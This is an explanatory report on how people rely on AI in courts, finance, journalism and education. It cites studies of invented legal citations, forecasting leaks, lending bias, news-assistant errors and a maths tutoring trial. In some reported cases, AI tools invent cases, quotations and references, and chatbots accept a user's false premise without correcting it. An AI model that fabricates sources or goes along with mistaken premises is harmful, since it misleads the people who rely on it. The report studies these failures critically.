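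The other side can respond to a false citation in a brief before the court acts on it, but Wingate's order took effect when he issued it. MeriTalk reports that it stopped Mississippi from enforcing a law restricting diversity programmes in public schools and universities. He replaced it three days later. If the parties hadn't noticed the errors, later lawyers could have cited the order as a genuine ruling, and anyone checking whether it existed would have found that it did. Wingate gave this risk as a reason for removing the order from public view. Removing it protects readers from a false precedent but makes it harder for outsiders to study what went wrong.

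Judge Wingate now has a second law clerk review every draft and attaches printed copies of all cited cases. Judge Neals banned AI from research and drafting in his chambers and added more review. A ban alone seems to protect less, because the intern who used ChatGPT on Neals's ruling was already breaking chambers policy and law school rules. Wingate's printed copies would expose an invented precedent even if nobody admitted using AI, but someone would still have to read the cases to find one that the draft misdescribed.

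Senator Chuck Grassley, in *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, argues that judges shouldn't escape responsibility by blaming their staff when lawyers can't. The Sixth Circuit did hold Howe responsible for relying on staff to supervise the AI's work. The cases differ in that both judges withdrew their rulings promptly, while Howe corrected nothing until the court asked. But judges have more power than lawyers to turn a mistake into an enforceable order, which is a reason to expect at least as much checking from them.

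Many judges now use these tools. Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) surveyed a random sample of 502 federal judges for *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, and 112 responded. Just over 60% of respondents had used an AI tool in their judicial work, and 22.4% used one at least weekly. They preferred legal products to general chatbots and used AI mostly for research. Court administrators had not offered AI training to 45.5% of respondents, and about a quarter had no official AI policy for their chambers.

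The low response rate leaves a lot of uncertainty. The 69 judges who reported using AI are 62% of those who replied but only 14% of those invited, and judges with an interest in AI may have been more likely to answer. Only six appeals judges took part. The survey also asked how often judges use AI, not how often it misleads them. (Experiments that compare language models with judges on invented cases address a different question, namely how each would decide.)

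### What the duty to verify requires

Lawyers had a duty to check their sources long before ChatGPT. Under Rule 11 of the US federal civil rules, anyone who files a document certifies that its legal claims have a proper basis, as far as she can tell after a reasonable inquiry. Castel applied that rule to Schwartz and LoDuca, and wrote that there is nothing inherently improper about using a reliable AI tool for assistance. The Fifth Circuit considered requiring filers to certify that a human had checked any AI-generated text, but decided the existing rules were enough.

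Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from 2024, how much a lawyer should check depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who has tested a program's contract summaries on a smaller set of documents may not need to reread every contract in a large collection. This resembles calibrated trust, since the lawyer checks less only where she has evidence that the tool works. Courts expect more checking of documents filed with them. In *Farris*, the Sixth Circuit instructed lawyers to examine every citation carefully.

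In England, the High Court addressed invented citations in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* in June 2025. It held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them. The duty also covers AI research done by somebody else. In one of the two cases before the court, a solicitor had relied on his client's research. Possible sanctions range from public criticism to contempt proceedings and referral to the police.

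US appeals courts likewise agree on the duty, but Kegler Brown, a law firm, notes that they differ on how harshly to punish lawyers who neglect it. Fines of the size in *Fletcher* may do little by themselves. The 30-citation brief in the earlier example had about a 26% chance of including a false citation. If courts catch half of the briefs that include one and impose a $2,500 fine each time, the average fine is about $325 per brief. Checking all 30 citations at five minutes each takes two and a half hours, which costs $750 if the lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour. A lawyer who considered only the fine would skip the check. The risk of losing a client, a fee or a licence is a much stronger incentive, but only for a lawyer who believes that the tool might be wrong. Schwartz testified that it had never occurred to him that ChatGPT could invent a case.

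People without lawyers have the same obligation under Rule 11 as lawyers do, but they have no licence to lose, and many have no subscription to a legal database. Of the 28 self-represented people in Charlotin's January sample, 16 received only a warning. It seems fair to be lenient with someone who didn't know that a chatbot could invent a judgment, but a warning after the filing can't prevent the first mistake.

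## Where does reliance on AI go wrong in finance?

A forecast of next year's share prices can't be checked when it is made, unlike a legal citation, which a lawyer can look up the same afternoon. Some financial judgements are never clearly shown to be right or wrong. For example, a bank doesn't find out whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid. Other mistakes take years to emerge, and a saver may learn only at retirement that she took bad advice. Partly for this reason, there is less evidence in finance than in medicine or law. Researchers have tested models without human users and have given AI advice to ordinary savers, but finance has little to compare with Qazi's trial of physicians or Charlotin's database of court decisions.

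### Forecasts of events the model has read about

Investors usually judge a forecasting method with a backtest, in which they run it on past data and compare its forecasts with what happened. The test is fair only if the method uses no information from after the date of each forecast. A language model can use such information even when its prompt contains only old news, because its training text may include articles about what happened next.

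*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2025) gives the example of Kodak. In July 2020 the company announced a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients, and the next day its shares rose by as much as 318%. The researchers gave Llama-3.3-70B only the company's name, its ticker symbol and the date of the rise, and asked whether the shares had gone up or down. The model gave "up" a probability of about 99.99%. Anyone who showed the model the original headline and treated its answer as a forecast would be mistaking its memory of the rise for an ability to predict it.

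Kodak is an extreme case. Across many companies, Gao and colleagues found that the model's reading of headlines predicted the next day's returns better where its recall was stronger. That extra accuracy disappeared for dates after the model's training data ended, so part of its apparent skill came from memory.

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, tested whether an instruction could stop a model from using its knowledge of later events. They asked GPT-4o whether US economic growth would exceed 2.5% in a given quarter and told it to ignore everything after 2010. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before that date and 98.0% for later ones. For quarters after its training data ended in October 2023, it was right 40% of the time. Fewer than ten such quarters had passed, so the 40% is very rough, but 98% is far too high for a genuine forecast.

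Hiding names didn't reliably work either. GPT-4o identified the furniture company Ethan Allen, along with the quarter and year, from the transcript of an investor call with all names, dates and figures removed. Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that better anonymization wouldn't solve the underlying problem. If a model has read the outcome, a correct answer could come from either skill or memory. Even a wrong answer doesn't rule out memory, because the model may be imitating a forecaster who doesn't know the outcome.

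Asking the model what it knows is no more reliable. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could pick the right value for past inflation rates, share prices and interest-rate decisions. The test excluded numerical questions that a guess of "same as last month" would get right. GPT-5 chose correctly 76% of the time, against about 27% by chance, yet it claimed to know only 38% of the facts in the full set. Telling it to answer as of an earlier date cut its claims to know the outcome from 39% to 1% but left its accuracy almost unchanged, so the instruction mainly made recall look like prediction. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) reports a similar failure for nine models on 477 forecasting questions.

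The leak matters a great deal for trading agents, which ask a language model what to buy and sell. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on such agents, cites evidence that they lose 51% to 62% of their Sharpe ratio once a test moves past the model's training data. The Sharpe ratio is the return above a safe investment divided by how much the return fluctuates, so an agent with a ratio of 2 in the backtest would fall to between 0.76 and 0.98. The model's memory of the test period may not explain the whole drop, because people tend to publish strategies that did well in a backtest, and some of those did well by luck.

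Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tried to separate skill from memory and luck. Given no market data, GPT-5.6 Luna ranked shares by how they had moved in parts of 2022, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.69 with the real one. For dates after its training data ended, the correlation was 0.25, which could have been chance. Wang then ran six models as trading agents 91 times over three periods in the US stock market. No run earned a statistically significant return beyond what its exposure to the market and to common investment styles would explain. The agents' decisions did about as well when the shares they chose were replaced with random ones from the same sector.

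Two runs that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, so one good year from one agent is very weak evidence of skill. A year is also too short to rule out modest skill, and most of the models were small or mid-sized.

Wang found another leak, which comes from the timing in the backtest and not from the model. A simple rule for trading on headlines earned 0.32% per trade when the backtest matched each headline to that day's closing price. It lost 0.07% per trade when the backtest used the actual publication times, because many of the headlines had come out after the market closed. An investor needs to ask about both leaks before believing a backtest.

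Training on later data doesn't always make a forecast look more accurate. In *Does Training on Future Data Pay?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn from series of numbers rather than text. In 18 of 20 comparisons for the US market, versions trained on later US returns were less accurate than versions whose training stopped before the forecast date. The reason may be that such models learn general patterns, which change over time, rather than what happened on a particular day.

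Language models may still be able to forecast, despite the leak. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models with web search estimate 16 US economic indicators before their official release, so the models couldn't have memorised the figures. Over six months, GPT-5 roughly matched the consensus of professional economists. But estimating last month's inflation is very different from picking shares, because much of the information needed is already public.

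### What the models contributed at Zillow and Deloitte

Zillow, a US property company, bought homes directly from their owners and resold them through its Zillow Offers business, using software to estimate what each would sell for. In November 2021 the company announced that it would close the business. In a letter to shareholders, it reported a $304 million write-down in a single quarter because it had paid more for homes than it now expected to sell them for. The chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the difficulty of forecasting house prices.

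Zillow's home-price forecasts clearly contributed to its losses, but managers decided how many homes to buy based on them. A forecast that is 5% too high costs $20,000 on one $400,000 home and $20 million on a thousand. Zillow's software was not a language model, but the case shows how a firm can turn a modest error into a very large loss by repeating it before it sees the results.

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte for about A$440,000 to review the system it uses to penalise jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. Deloitte used a language model in preparing the report, which was published in July 2025 with invented quotations attributed to a federal court judge and references to academic work that doesn't exist. Neither Deloitte's checks nor the department's stopped its publication. A researcher named Rudge noticed the errors. The department's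 correspondence shows that a senior official demanded an answer from Deloitte the same day, after a media enquiry about an academic's concerns.

The revised version disclosed that Deloitte had used GPT-4o for what it called "traceability and documentation gaps", according to an article reposted by RealKM (2025). Rudge told the newspaper that this amounted to a confession that Deloitte had used AI for a core analytical task. Deloitte maintained that the corrections did not affect the report's findings (Fortune, 2025). These accounts show that the model helped produce the report and that the errors look like hallucinations, but not which passages it wrote or whether it influenced the conclusions. Readers can't easily tell either, because they can't check a claim against a false reference.

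Deloitte apologised to the department in October (Deloitte, 2025). According to CFO Dive, it refunded more than A$97,000, about 22% of the contract's original value.

### Credit scores with too little behind them

A credit score can predict default well for most applicants but poorly for people with "thin" files, meaning few past loans or a short credit history. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, measured the difference using credit reports on 50 million US consumers. For rejected mortgage applicants, they checked whether the person later defaulted on other debts, such as car loans. The score was 7% to 9% worse at separating people who would default from people who wouldn't among minority and low-income applicants.

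A less precise score hurts good borrowers even if it isn't biased against them. A sensible lender gives a noisy score less weight and assumes that the applicant is closer to average:

estimated creditworthiness = average + w × (score − average), where w = V / (V + N)

V is the variance in people's true creditworthiness, and N is the variance of the noise in their scores. If the two are equal, w is 0.5, and an applicant who scores 100 points above average gets credit for 50 of them. Blattner and Nelson estimate that the standard deviation of the noise is 2.2 times as high for minority applicants. That makes N 4.84 times as large and w about 0.17, so the same 100 points would count for only 17. The starting value of 0.5 is invented, and real lenders also have other information. The same adjustment helps applicants with bad scores, so some loans go to the wrong people.

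Blattner and Nelson trained separate models for each group and tried machine learning with hundreds of variables, but the gap in how precise the scores were barely changed. They attribute roughly half of that gap to differences in what the credit files contained, and estimate that making scores equally precise would cut the gap in mortgage approval rates by about half. The problem can also perpetuate itself, since someone who can't get a loan can't build up a record of repaying one.

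Language models could in principle supplement a thin credit file by reading other documents, such as bank statements, but they can also introduce errors. *MortarBench* (2026), a test of AI systems for processing mortgage applications, inserted transfers from invented people and companies into applicants' bank statements. Seven models labelled transfers from people with English names as foreign 15.7% of the time. For transfers from companies, translating the sender's name into another language raised the rate of foreign labels by an average of 64.9 percentage points. Applicants may have to explain transfers that look foreign, even though a name is weak evidence of where money came from.

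*Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) tested four AI models on real US mortgage applications, changing whether the home was in a mostly white or a minority neighbourhood while keeping the finances identical. Three of the models rejected the minority-neighbourhood versions significantly more often, by up to 20.6 percentage points. With identical finances, thin credit files can't explain the gap. The models were small and freely available, so the figures are not estimates of what lenders' own systems do.

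Telling the models to avoid bias didn't consistently help, and it widened the gap in how often they gave "Other" as the reason for a rejection. US law requires lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons, partly so that they can correct mistakes. An applicant who is told only "Other" can't easily find and dispute a mistake such as a wrong income figure. A lender that audits only its approval rates would miss the gap in reasons.

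### Asking a chatbot about money

Chatbots seem better at the general principles of personal finance than at facts that change. In 2026 the UK consumer group Which? put 15 common money questions to five free AI tools and had experts mark the answers. Average accuracy marks ranged from 58% for ChatGPT and Perplexity to 67% for Google's Gemini. The tools explained equity release well, but ChatGPT invented a savings product, and two others quoted capital gains tax rates that had been out of date since October 2024. Google objected that 15 questions are not a representative sample, and OpenAI got different results in its own tests with web search. Both objections are reasons to doubt the percentages as measures of general accuracy, but not to doubt the individual mistakes.

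A chatbot may also accept a mistake in the question. In a test from November 2025, Which? asked how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance for an ISA, a tax-free savings account. The limit is £20,000, but neither ChatGPT nor Microsoft's Copilot pointed this out.

Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, judged the broad advice more favourably. They asked 1,000 US adults to write requests for help with spending and investing, gave these to GPT-5.2, and simulated what would happen to people who followed the answers throughout their lives. Most would have built up larger savings and moved into diversified share funds, much as standard economic theory recommends. The advice was weaker on adjusting to events. For example, it would have led people to cut their spending sharply after losing a job, even when they had enough savings to avoid it.

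GPT-5.2 also recommended putting more into shares when men wrote the requests than when women did. About two-thirds of the difference in recommendations for diversified funds came from differences in what men and women wrote. The rest came from the model, which recommended more shares when the researchers labelled an identical request as a man's.

In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension among 11 products, with a bonus that depended on performance. Each participant then saw one of two AI recommendations, a riskier one from GPT-4 Turbo or a safer one from GPT-4o, and could revise the portfolio. Of the participants, 81% changed their portfolios, and nearly all of them moved towards the advice, typically about halfway.

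The gap between the final portfolios was about 37% of the gap between the two recommendations. If one recommendation put 40 percentage points more into risky funds than the other, the people who received it would end up with about 15 points more in those funds. Participants therefore took on more or less risk depending on which model wrote their advice, with no detectable effect on their portfolios' Sharpe ratios, which measure return relative to risk. Neither recommended portfolio was wrong, so the experiment can't measure a rate of overreliance, but it does show that people gave their own first choice considerable weight.

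In July 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms treat their customers, surveyed 666 people aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were considering them. According to the FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, 38% thought it was fine to base an investment decision solely on AI output, although 73% knew that AI can give inaccurate information. Older or less interested savers may behave differently. In France, 59% of people who hold investment products told the regulator AMF that they never use AI to guide their investments.

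### Many firms, one trade

Shared errors are especially dangerous in markets because each firm's trades change the price for the others. Suppose one of ten funds uses a model that recommends selling after a certain announcement. The other nine can buy, and the price may hardly move. If all ten use the model, the price has to fall much further before anyone will buy, and the fall may lead the model to recommend more selling.

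Something like this happened with older software in August 2007, when several hedge funds with similar computer-driven strategies lost heavily within a few days. The researchers Khandani and Lo concluded that one large fund had probably sold its holdings in a hurry, pushing down the prices of shares that the others also held.

Warnings about language models still describe what could happen. In 2024 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, warned that wide use of the same models and data could make firms' trades more alike. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee raised a similar concern in 2025. In *The Mills Review*, a report commissioned by the FCA, Mills (2026) says that shared models "could generate" herding and common points of failure. In the UK Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), members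 of Parliament criticised regulators for waiting to see what happens. They want the FCA and the Bank to test how firms would cope with a market shock triggered by AI systems, according to BusinessWorld's *Britain needs ‘AI stress tests’ for financial services, lawmakers say*.

Experiments offer mixed evidence on whether AI agents herd. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* cites research in which AI agents herded less than people did, except when their instructions included analysts' ratings, which they copied. In Wang's backtests, the five models that traded regularly all favoured the shares with the most positive news scores. The models came from several companies but had all received the same scores in the same format. Buying models from different suppliers may therefore do little to prevent herding if every firm feeds them the same data.

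### Who answers for the result

A financial firm remains responsible for what it does with AI. The law firm Linklaters explains that the UK has no AI-specific rules for financial services, so the general ones apply. The Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and the Senior Managers Regime makes named executives accountable for their parts of the business. Mills concludes that both still work, but warns that responsibility becomes harder to trace when models change often and firms depend on outside suppliers. In France, the AMF (2026) cites reminders from European and international regulators that a firm's management is responsible for its AI systems.

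These rules mostly don't cover general chatbots. In the EU, giving investment advice requires authorisation, which no publicly available AI tool had in October 2025, according to the European regulator ESMA (cited in Euronews, 2025). The FCA doesn't regulate general-purpose chatbots either, so a UK investor who loses money by following one can't turn to the official compensation scheme or the financial ombudsman. 32% of the young investors in the FCA's survey thought they could. Mills recommended that the FCA reconsider which services its rules should cover, and in July 2026 the FCA committed to a review within three to six months, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*.

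## What happens when newsrooms and readers rely on AI for facts?

A reporter can check most of the facts in a story on the day she writes it, whereas a forecast about share prices can't be checked that soon. She may now ask an AI system to find and summarise documents, pull out quotations or check a claim. Her readers may skip the article and ask an assistant such as ChatGPT what happened. If an AI system misleads the reporter, an editor may notice before publication, and the outlet can print a correction afterwards. If it misleads a reader, probably nobody else sees the wrong answer.

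### What assistants tell readers

In December 2024 the BBC tested ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity. It gave them access to its website and asked them about the news, and journalists who knew each subject reviewed the answers (Owen, 2025). The journalists found significant problems in 51% of the answers, according to Advanced Television's *Study* (2025). The AI tools introduced factual errors in 19% of the answers that cited the BBC. They also credited quotations to BBC articles, and 13% of these differed from the original or did not appear in the article.

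A larger study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, followed in 2025, led by the BBC and coordinated by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. In May and June, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to free versions of the four assistants, in 14 languages. The questions came from real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?", and the researchers didn't pick them for difficulty. 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written each one. They assessed accuracy, sourcing, context, whether the answer separated opinion from fact, and whether it added opinions to a broadcaster's reporting. An inaccuracy counted as significant if it could materially mislead a reader.

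The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, and 20% had significant problems with accuracy. Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations, 12% had serious errors in those quotations.

The headline of the EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) overstates the finding by applying the 45% figure to misrepresentation. That figure also includes correct answers with no link or a link to an irrelevant page. Gemini raised the average because it had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly from poor sourcing, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three assistants. Without Gemini, the overall figure would be about 34%. All four assistants had similar rates of significant accuracy problems, from 18% to 22% of answers. Those rates are a better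 estimate of how often a reader would have come away with a wrong fact, though missing context can also mislead.

Bad sourcing does a different kind of harm because it takes away the reader's easiest way to check whether an answer is wrong. In a narrower test in March 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked them to identify each article, its publisher and its web address. An ordinary Google search could trace the excerpts to the original articles, yet the tools were wrong more often than right and seldom expressed doubt.

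The EBU and BBC study has some weaknesses. Each question included an instruction to use a particular broadcaster's reporting where possible. Few ordinary users would give this instruction, and it may have caused some of the sourcing problems. The broadcasters also have a commercial and political interest in the result, although hiding the assistants' names kept the journalists from favouring one over another. The journalists didn't grade ordinary news articles by the same rules, so the study can't show how much worse the assistants were than a newspaper.

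### Have the answers improved?

The BBC took part in both rounds, which allows a direct comparison of 362 answers from the first with 237 from the second.

| Share of BBC answers with significant problems | December 2024 | May–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 51% | 37% |
| Accuracy | 31% | 25% |
| Context | 22% | 13% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 12% | 3% |

The overall fall is unlikely to be due to chance, but the fall in accuracy problems could be, given so few answers. Two changes between the rounds also bias the comparison in opposite directions. The BBC used paid versions of three assistants in the first round and free versions in the second, which would hide some improvement. But the second round's questions had to be fixed further in advance, so they probably covered fewer developing stories, which are the hardest for assistants.

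These figures are weak evidence about the assistants of late 2026. ChatGPT was then running on GPT-4o, which OpenAI had replaced as the default by October 2025. The EBU has said it wants to repeat the research regularly, but coverage of its campaign for AI regulation in July 2026 still used the October 2025 results, as in Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

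A newer test is more encouraging, though it measures something else. In August 2026, the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard published a test of six chatbots and four search engines, using 30 questions built on foreign propaganda. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) gives the example of a question about why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv. Russia had shelled it, and every chatbot caught the falsehood. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked such claims and repeated them uncritically less often than the search engines did. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse.

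That last result may matter most, because far more people see those summaries than ask a chatbot for news. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) describes a survey of nine countries in which 57% of people had seen an AI answer or summary in search results in the past week. In the six of those countries with earlier data, 9% had used AI for news. Google limits the damage by withholding its summaries from some searches about breaking news.

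### Why news is a hard case

News is newer than most of what a model learned in training. Pope Francis died in April 2025, but in late May ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot still named him as the current pope in some answers. Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date of his death.

Searching the web helps only in part, because the model still has to identify the most current article. Suppose a broadcaster reports 150 deaths from an earthquake on Friday, 1,600 on Saturday and 3,000 a week later. Each report was correct when it came out, and a search may return all three. An assistant that answers "1,600" can link to a genuine article containing that number, so a reader who follows the link will see the answer confirmed unless she also checks the date. Even when sourcing problems were excluded, the assistants gave answers with significant problems 47% of the time when asked how many people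 had died in the Myanmar earthquake of March 2025. They did so 9% of the time when asked how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, which had been settled for years. When the BBC asked about bird flu, Copilot cited a 2006 article for its claim that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford.

Language models also have difficulty with quotations because they produce likely wording, and a good paraphrase is nearly as likely as the original. A paraphrase does no harm in a summary, but putting it in quotation marks misstates what the person said. When the BBC asked why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike, Perplexity quoted the union leader Sharon Graham as objecting to "drastic pay reductions", but she had said "savage pay cuts". The two phrases mean much the same thing, but a union leader chooses a word like "savage" on purpose. Two other quotations in the same answer, attributed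 to the union and the city council, appear to have no source.

Journalists also quote each other, so a small distortion can spread. ChatGPT told Radio-Canada that Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, had called US tariffs a "stupid trade war". He had actually called them "a very stupid thing to do". Several outlets had quoted only the word "stupid" and added "trade war" in their own words, and the broadcaster's reviewer thought ChatGPT had probably joined the two. A reader who searched for the phrase would have found several reputable articles that seemed to support it. Deliberate falsehoods spread in a similar way. Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) reports that chatbots have used a sanctioned propaganda outlet as a source. Agreement among several articles, or among chatbots that draw on them, is weak evidence if they all rely on the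 same original report.

On a developing story, the right answer is often that nobody knows yet, but assistants rarely said so. They refused only 17 of the 3,113 questions in the full EBU and BBC study, about 0.5%, compared with 3% in the BBC's first round. Most of these questions had answers, and a refusal isn't always better than an attempt. But one BBC reviewer complained that Gemini filled a gap with explanation where a good journalist would have stated the limits of what was known.

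### Do readers check?

Most people still don't rely on AI assistants for news. In the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), part of a large international survey, 10% of people used chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and 1% called AI their main source. Weekly use was higher among people aged 18 to 24, at 17%. Among chatbot users, 44% trusted news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users.

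Only 4% of respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original story, against 19% for search engines. The 4% is a share of all respondents, including people who never use chatbots for news. About 9% in these countries do use them, so the 4% amounts to roughly 45% of users (37% to 53%, allowing for rounding), though people tend to overstate habits like this one. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) gives a figure of one in four for ChatGPT users in general. The Reuters Institute also found that chatbot users who click through are more likely than search users to do so to verify the news, which suggests that some of them know the answers need checking.

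Asking a chatbot whether a source is reliable is a less useful way to check. A third of people who use chatbots for news do this, but in the experiment on rating news outlets, models rated many reliable sites as unreliable, and their ratings depended partly on the site's name.

Trust doesn't seem to be the main reason people use these systems. In the survey Simon describes, 64% of users gave faster or easier answers as a reason, and only 21% said the information was more reliable than elsewhere. Even so, 72% of those who used AI for news trusted its answers, compared with 44% in the Reuters Institute's survey. Perhaps people trust answers they have read more than they trust chatbot news in general, but the two surveys also covered different countries.

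It is hard to say whether 72% is too high. If four in five answers are accurate, as in the 2025 study, someone who generally trusts them is right to do so for a question about the World Cup but not for a death toll. That person needs the specific trust that Lee and See describe, which a survey question about general trust can't measure.

### When reporters skip the source

In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a summer reading list on which most of the books did not exist, although their supposed authors did. The list was part of a supplement the paper had bought from King Features, which sells ready-made content to newspapers. The freelance writer had compiled it with AI and later admitted he hadn't checked the results. The paper's newsroom hadn't reviewed the supplement either. Anyone could have found the problem within minutes by looking up the titles in a library catalogue, but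 each party could assume that another had checked. *The Philadelphia Inquirer* published the same list.

In February 2026 the technology site *Ars Technica*, which had more reason to be careful because it regularly covers AI, retracted an article because it contained quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to a real person. The man pointed out that he had never said the words. The reporter explained that he had been working while ill and had used AI tools to help him pull quotations from the man's blog. He ended up with paraphrases and did not check them against the post.

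*Ars Technica* already had a rule against publishing AI-generated material unless it was labelled as a demonstration. The reporter wasn't trying to get around the rule, because he thought the tool was finding text rather than writing it. The English prosecutor who cited a non-existent precedent may have made the same mistake.

A reporter can check a quotation in seconds by pasting it into the source's own search box, so there is little reason to leave it unchecked. Errors also accumulate across answers, as they do across the citations in a legal brief. At the 12% rate in the EBU and BBC study, a reporter who copied quotations from ten answers would have a 72% chance of printing at least one serious mistake if errors were independent, though newer systems should do better.

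An editor's review doesn't guarantee a careful reading. The Media Copilot, a trade site, publishes articles drafted by AI and edited by people, and discloses this. In November 2026 it published *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), which states that "the supplied source does not address" whether labels change how people feel about AI-made news. This reads like a note from the model about its own instructions, since readers don't know what source was supplied. The sentence is harmless and the survey figures around it match Simon's account, but an editor reading from the audience's point of view would have questioned it.

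### Searching documents that nobody could read in full

AI has also helped reporters find things they would otherwise have missed. In 2024 *The New York Times* obtained hundreds of hours of recorded meetings of a network of US election activists. Its journalists used language models to find relevant passages in the transcripts, then checked the recordings to confirm what people had said before publishing it.

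The division of labour works because the two types of error have very different consequences. Suppose a reporter has 50,000 leaked documents, of which 200 show wrongdoing. A model flags 1,000, including 160 of the 200. She reads all 1,000, discards the 840 false alarms and can quote directly from the other 160. The false alarms take some of her time, but none of them reaches the public, provided she reads the documents themselves and not the model's summaries.

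The 40 documents that the model missed are harder to deal with. If she reads 500 of the 49,000 unflagged documents at random, she has about a two-in-three chance of finding none of them. So she can safely report what is in the 160 documents, but she shouldn't write that there were only 160, or that an official never raised an objection. A claim that something is absent from the files depends entirely on the model's judgement, and reading the flagged documents does nothing to test it. She could get a better idea of how much the model misses by running a differently worded search, or by first hiding some documents she knows to be relevant and checking whether the model finds them.

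### Newsroom policies and public trust

Newsrooms use AI widely. The Reuters Institute describes a database, built by the journalist Katya Gorchinskaya, that tracks thousands of cases of news organisations adopting AI, with examples in 142 countries. Policies on its use vary in how much they help a reporter on deadline. The Associated Press told staff in 2023 to treat anything a generative tool produces as unvetted source material. This is more useful than a general call for human oversight, because reporters already know what to do with an unvetted tip. The rule would have covered the quotations in *Ars Technica* whether or not the reporter considered them AI-generated. It would have helped the *Sun-Times* only if the paper had also imposed it on its suppliers, because the newsroom never looked at the supplement.

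Promising human involvement reassures the public only a little. Abu-Fadel reports from the nine-country survey that 12% of people were comfortable with news made entirely by AI, rising to 19% with some human oversight. This low comfort and the 72% of AI news users who trust the answers they get can both be true, because few people use AI for news. If 9% of people do and 72% of those trust it, the trusting users make up between 6% and 7% of everyone.

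People may also hold journalists to a higher standard than AI assistants, and news outlets can lose trust over errors they didn't make. The EBU and BBC cite research in which 42% of adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its reporting contained errors. Gemini answered a question about Elon Musk with jokes from a Radio France comedy segment and presented them as the broadcaster's reporting.

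## What happens when teachers and students hand judgement to AI?

In education, the judgement people delegate is often the skill they are supposed to be learning. A student who asks a chatbot for the equation of a line may gain nothing from a correct answer, because her teacher set the problem so that she would practise finding the equation herself. This differs from a reader asking for a death toll, who only wants the right number. The usual measures of reliance don't capture the student's loss, because they count accepting a correct answer as a success.

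### Practising with a chatbot

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, measured the loss in learning among nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. Each class had four 90-minute maths sessions in autumn 2023. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students worked on practice problems, and then they sat a closed-book exam with very similar problems. Some classes practised with only their notes and textbook. Others used GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, or GPT Tutor, which used the same model (GPT-4) but had instructions to give hints and never the full solution. Teachers also gave GPT Tutor the correct solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes.

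During practice, students without AI earned 28% of the marks. Students using GPT Base scored 14 percentage points higher, and those using GPT Tutor scored 36 points higher. In the exam, where nobody had AI, the students who had practised without it scored 32%. Those who had used GPT Base scored about five points lower, and those who had used GPT Tutor scored almost the same as the group without AI. The five-point gap is often quoted as 17% because it is expressed relative to a low average. It is about a fifth of a standard deviation, the usual unit for comparing tests with different scales.

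Students who had used GPT Base did not realise they had learned less, and those who had used GPT Tutor believed they had done significantly better in the exam, though they hadn't. Both tools narrowed the gap between strong and weak students during practice, but the gap returned in the exam. A teacher who looked only at the practice scores would have misjudged who needed help.

GPT Base was often wrong, so it might have taught students bad methods. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the working-paper version of the study, reports a test of this explanation. The researchers asked GPT Base each of the 57 practice problems ten times, and it answered correctly 51% of the time. If its faulty reasoning had misled students, they should have done worst on exam problems whose practice versions it tended to get wrong, but the researchers found no clear sign of this. During practice, the message students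 sent most often was "What is the answer?", and they lost about as many marks when GPT Base made arithmetic errors as when its reasoning was wrong, although they could have caught the arithmetic errors.

It seems that students copied answers without working through them, and that this did more harm than the model's errors. A more accurate model would have raised the practice scores without giving students more practice at solving problems. The hints probably protected the students who used GPT Tutor, but the trial didn't test them separately from the correct solutions, which GPT Tutor also had. The exam came straight after the practice, so it didn't measure what students would remember a month later.

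### Three trials that disagree

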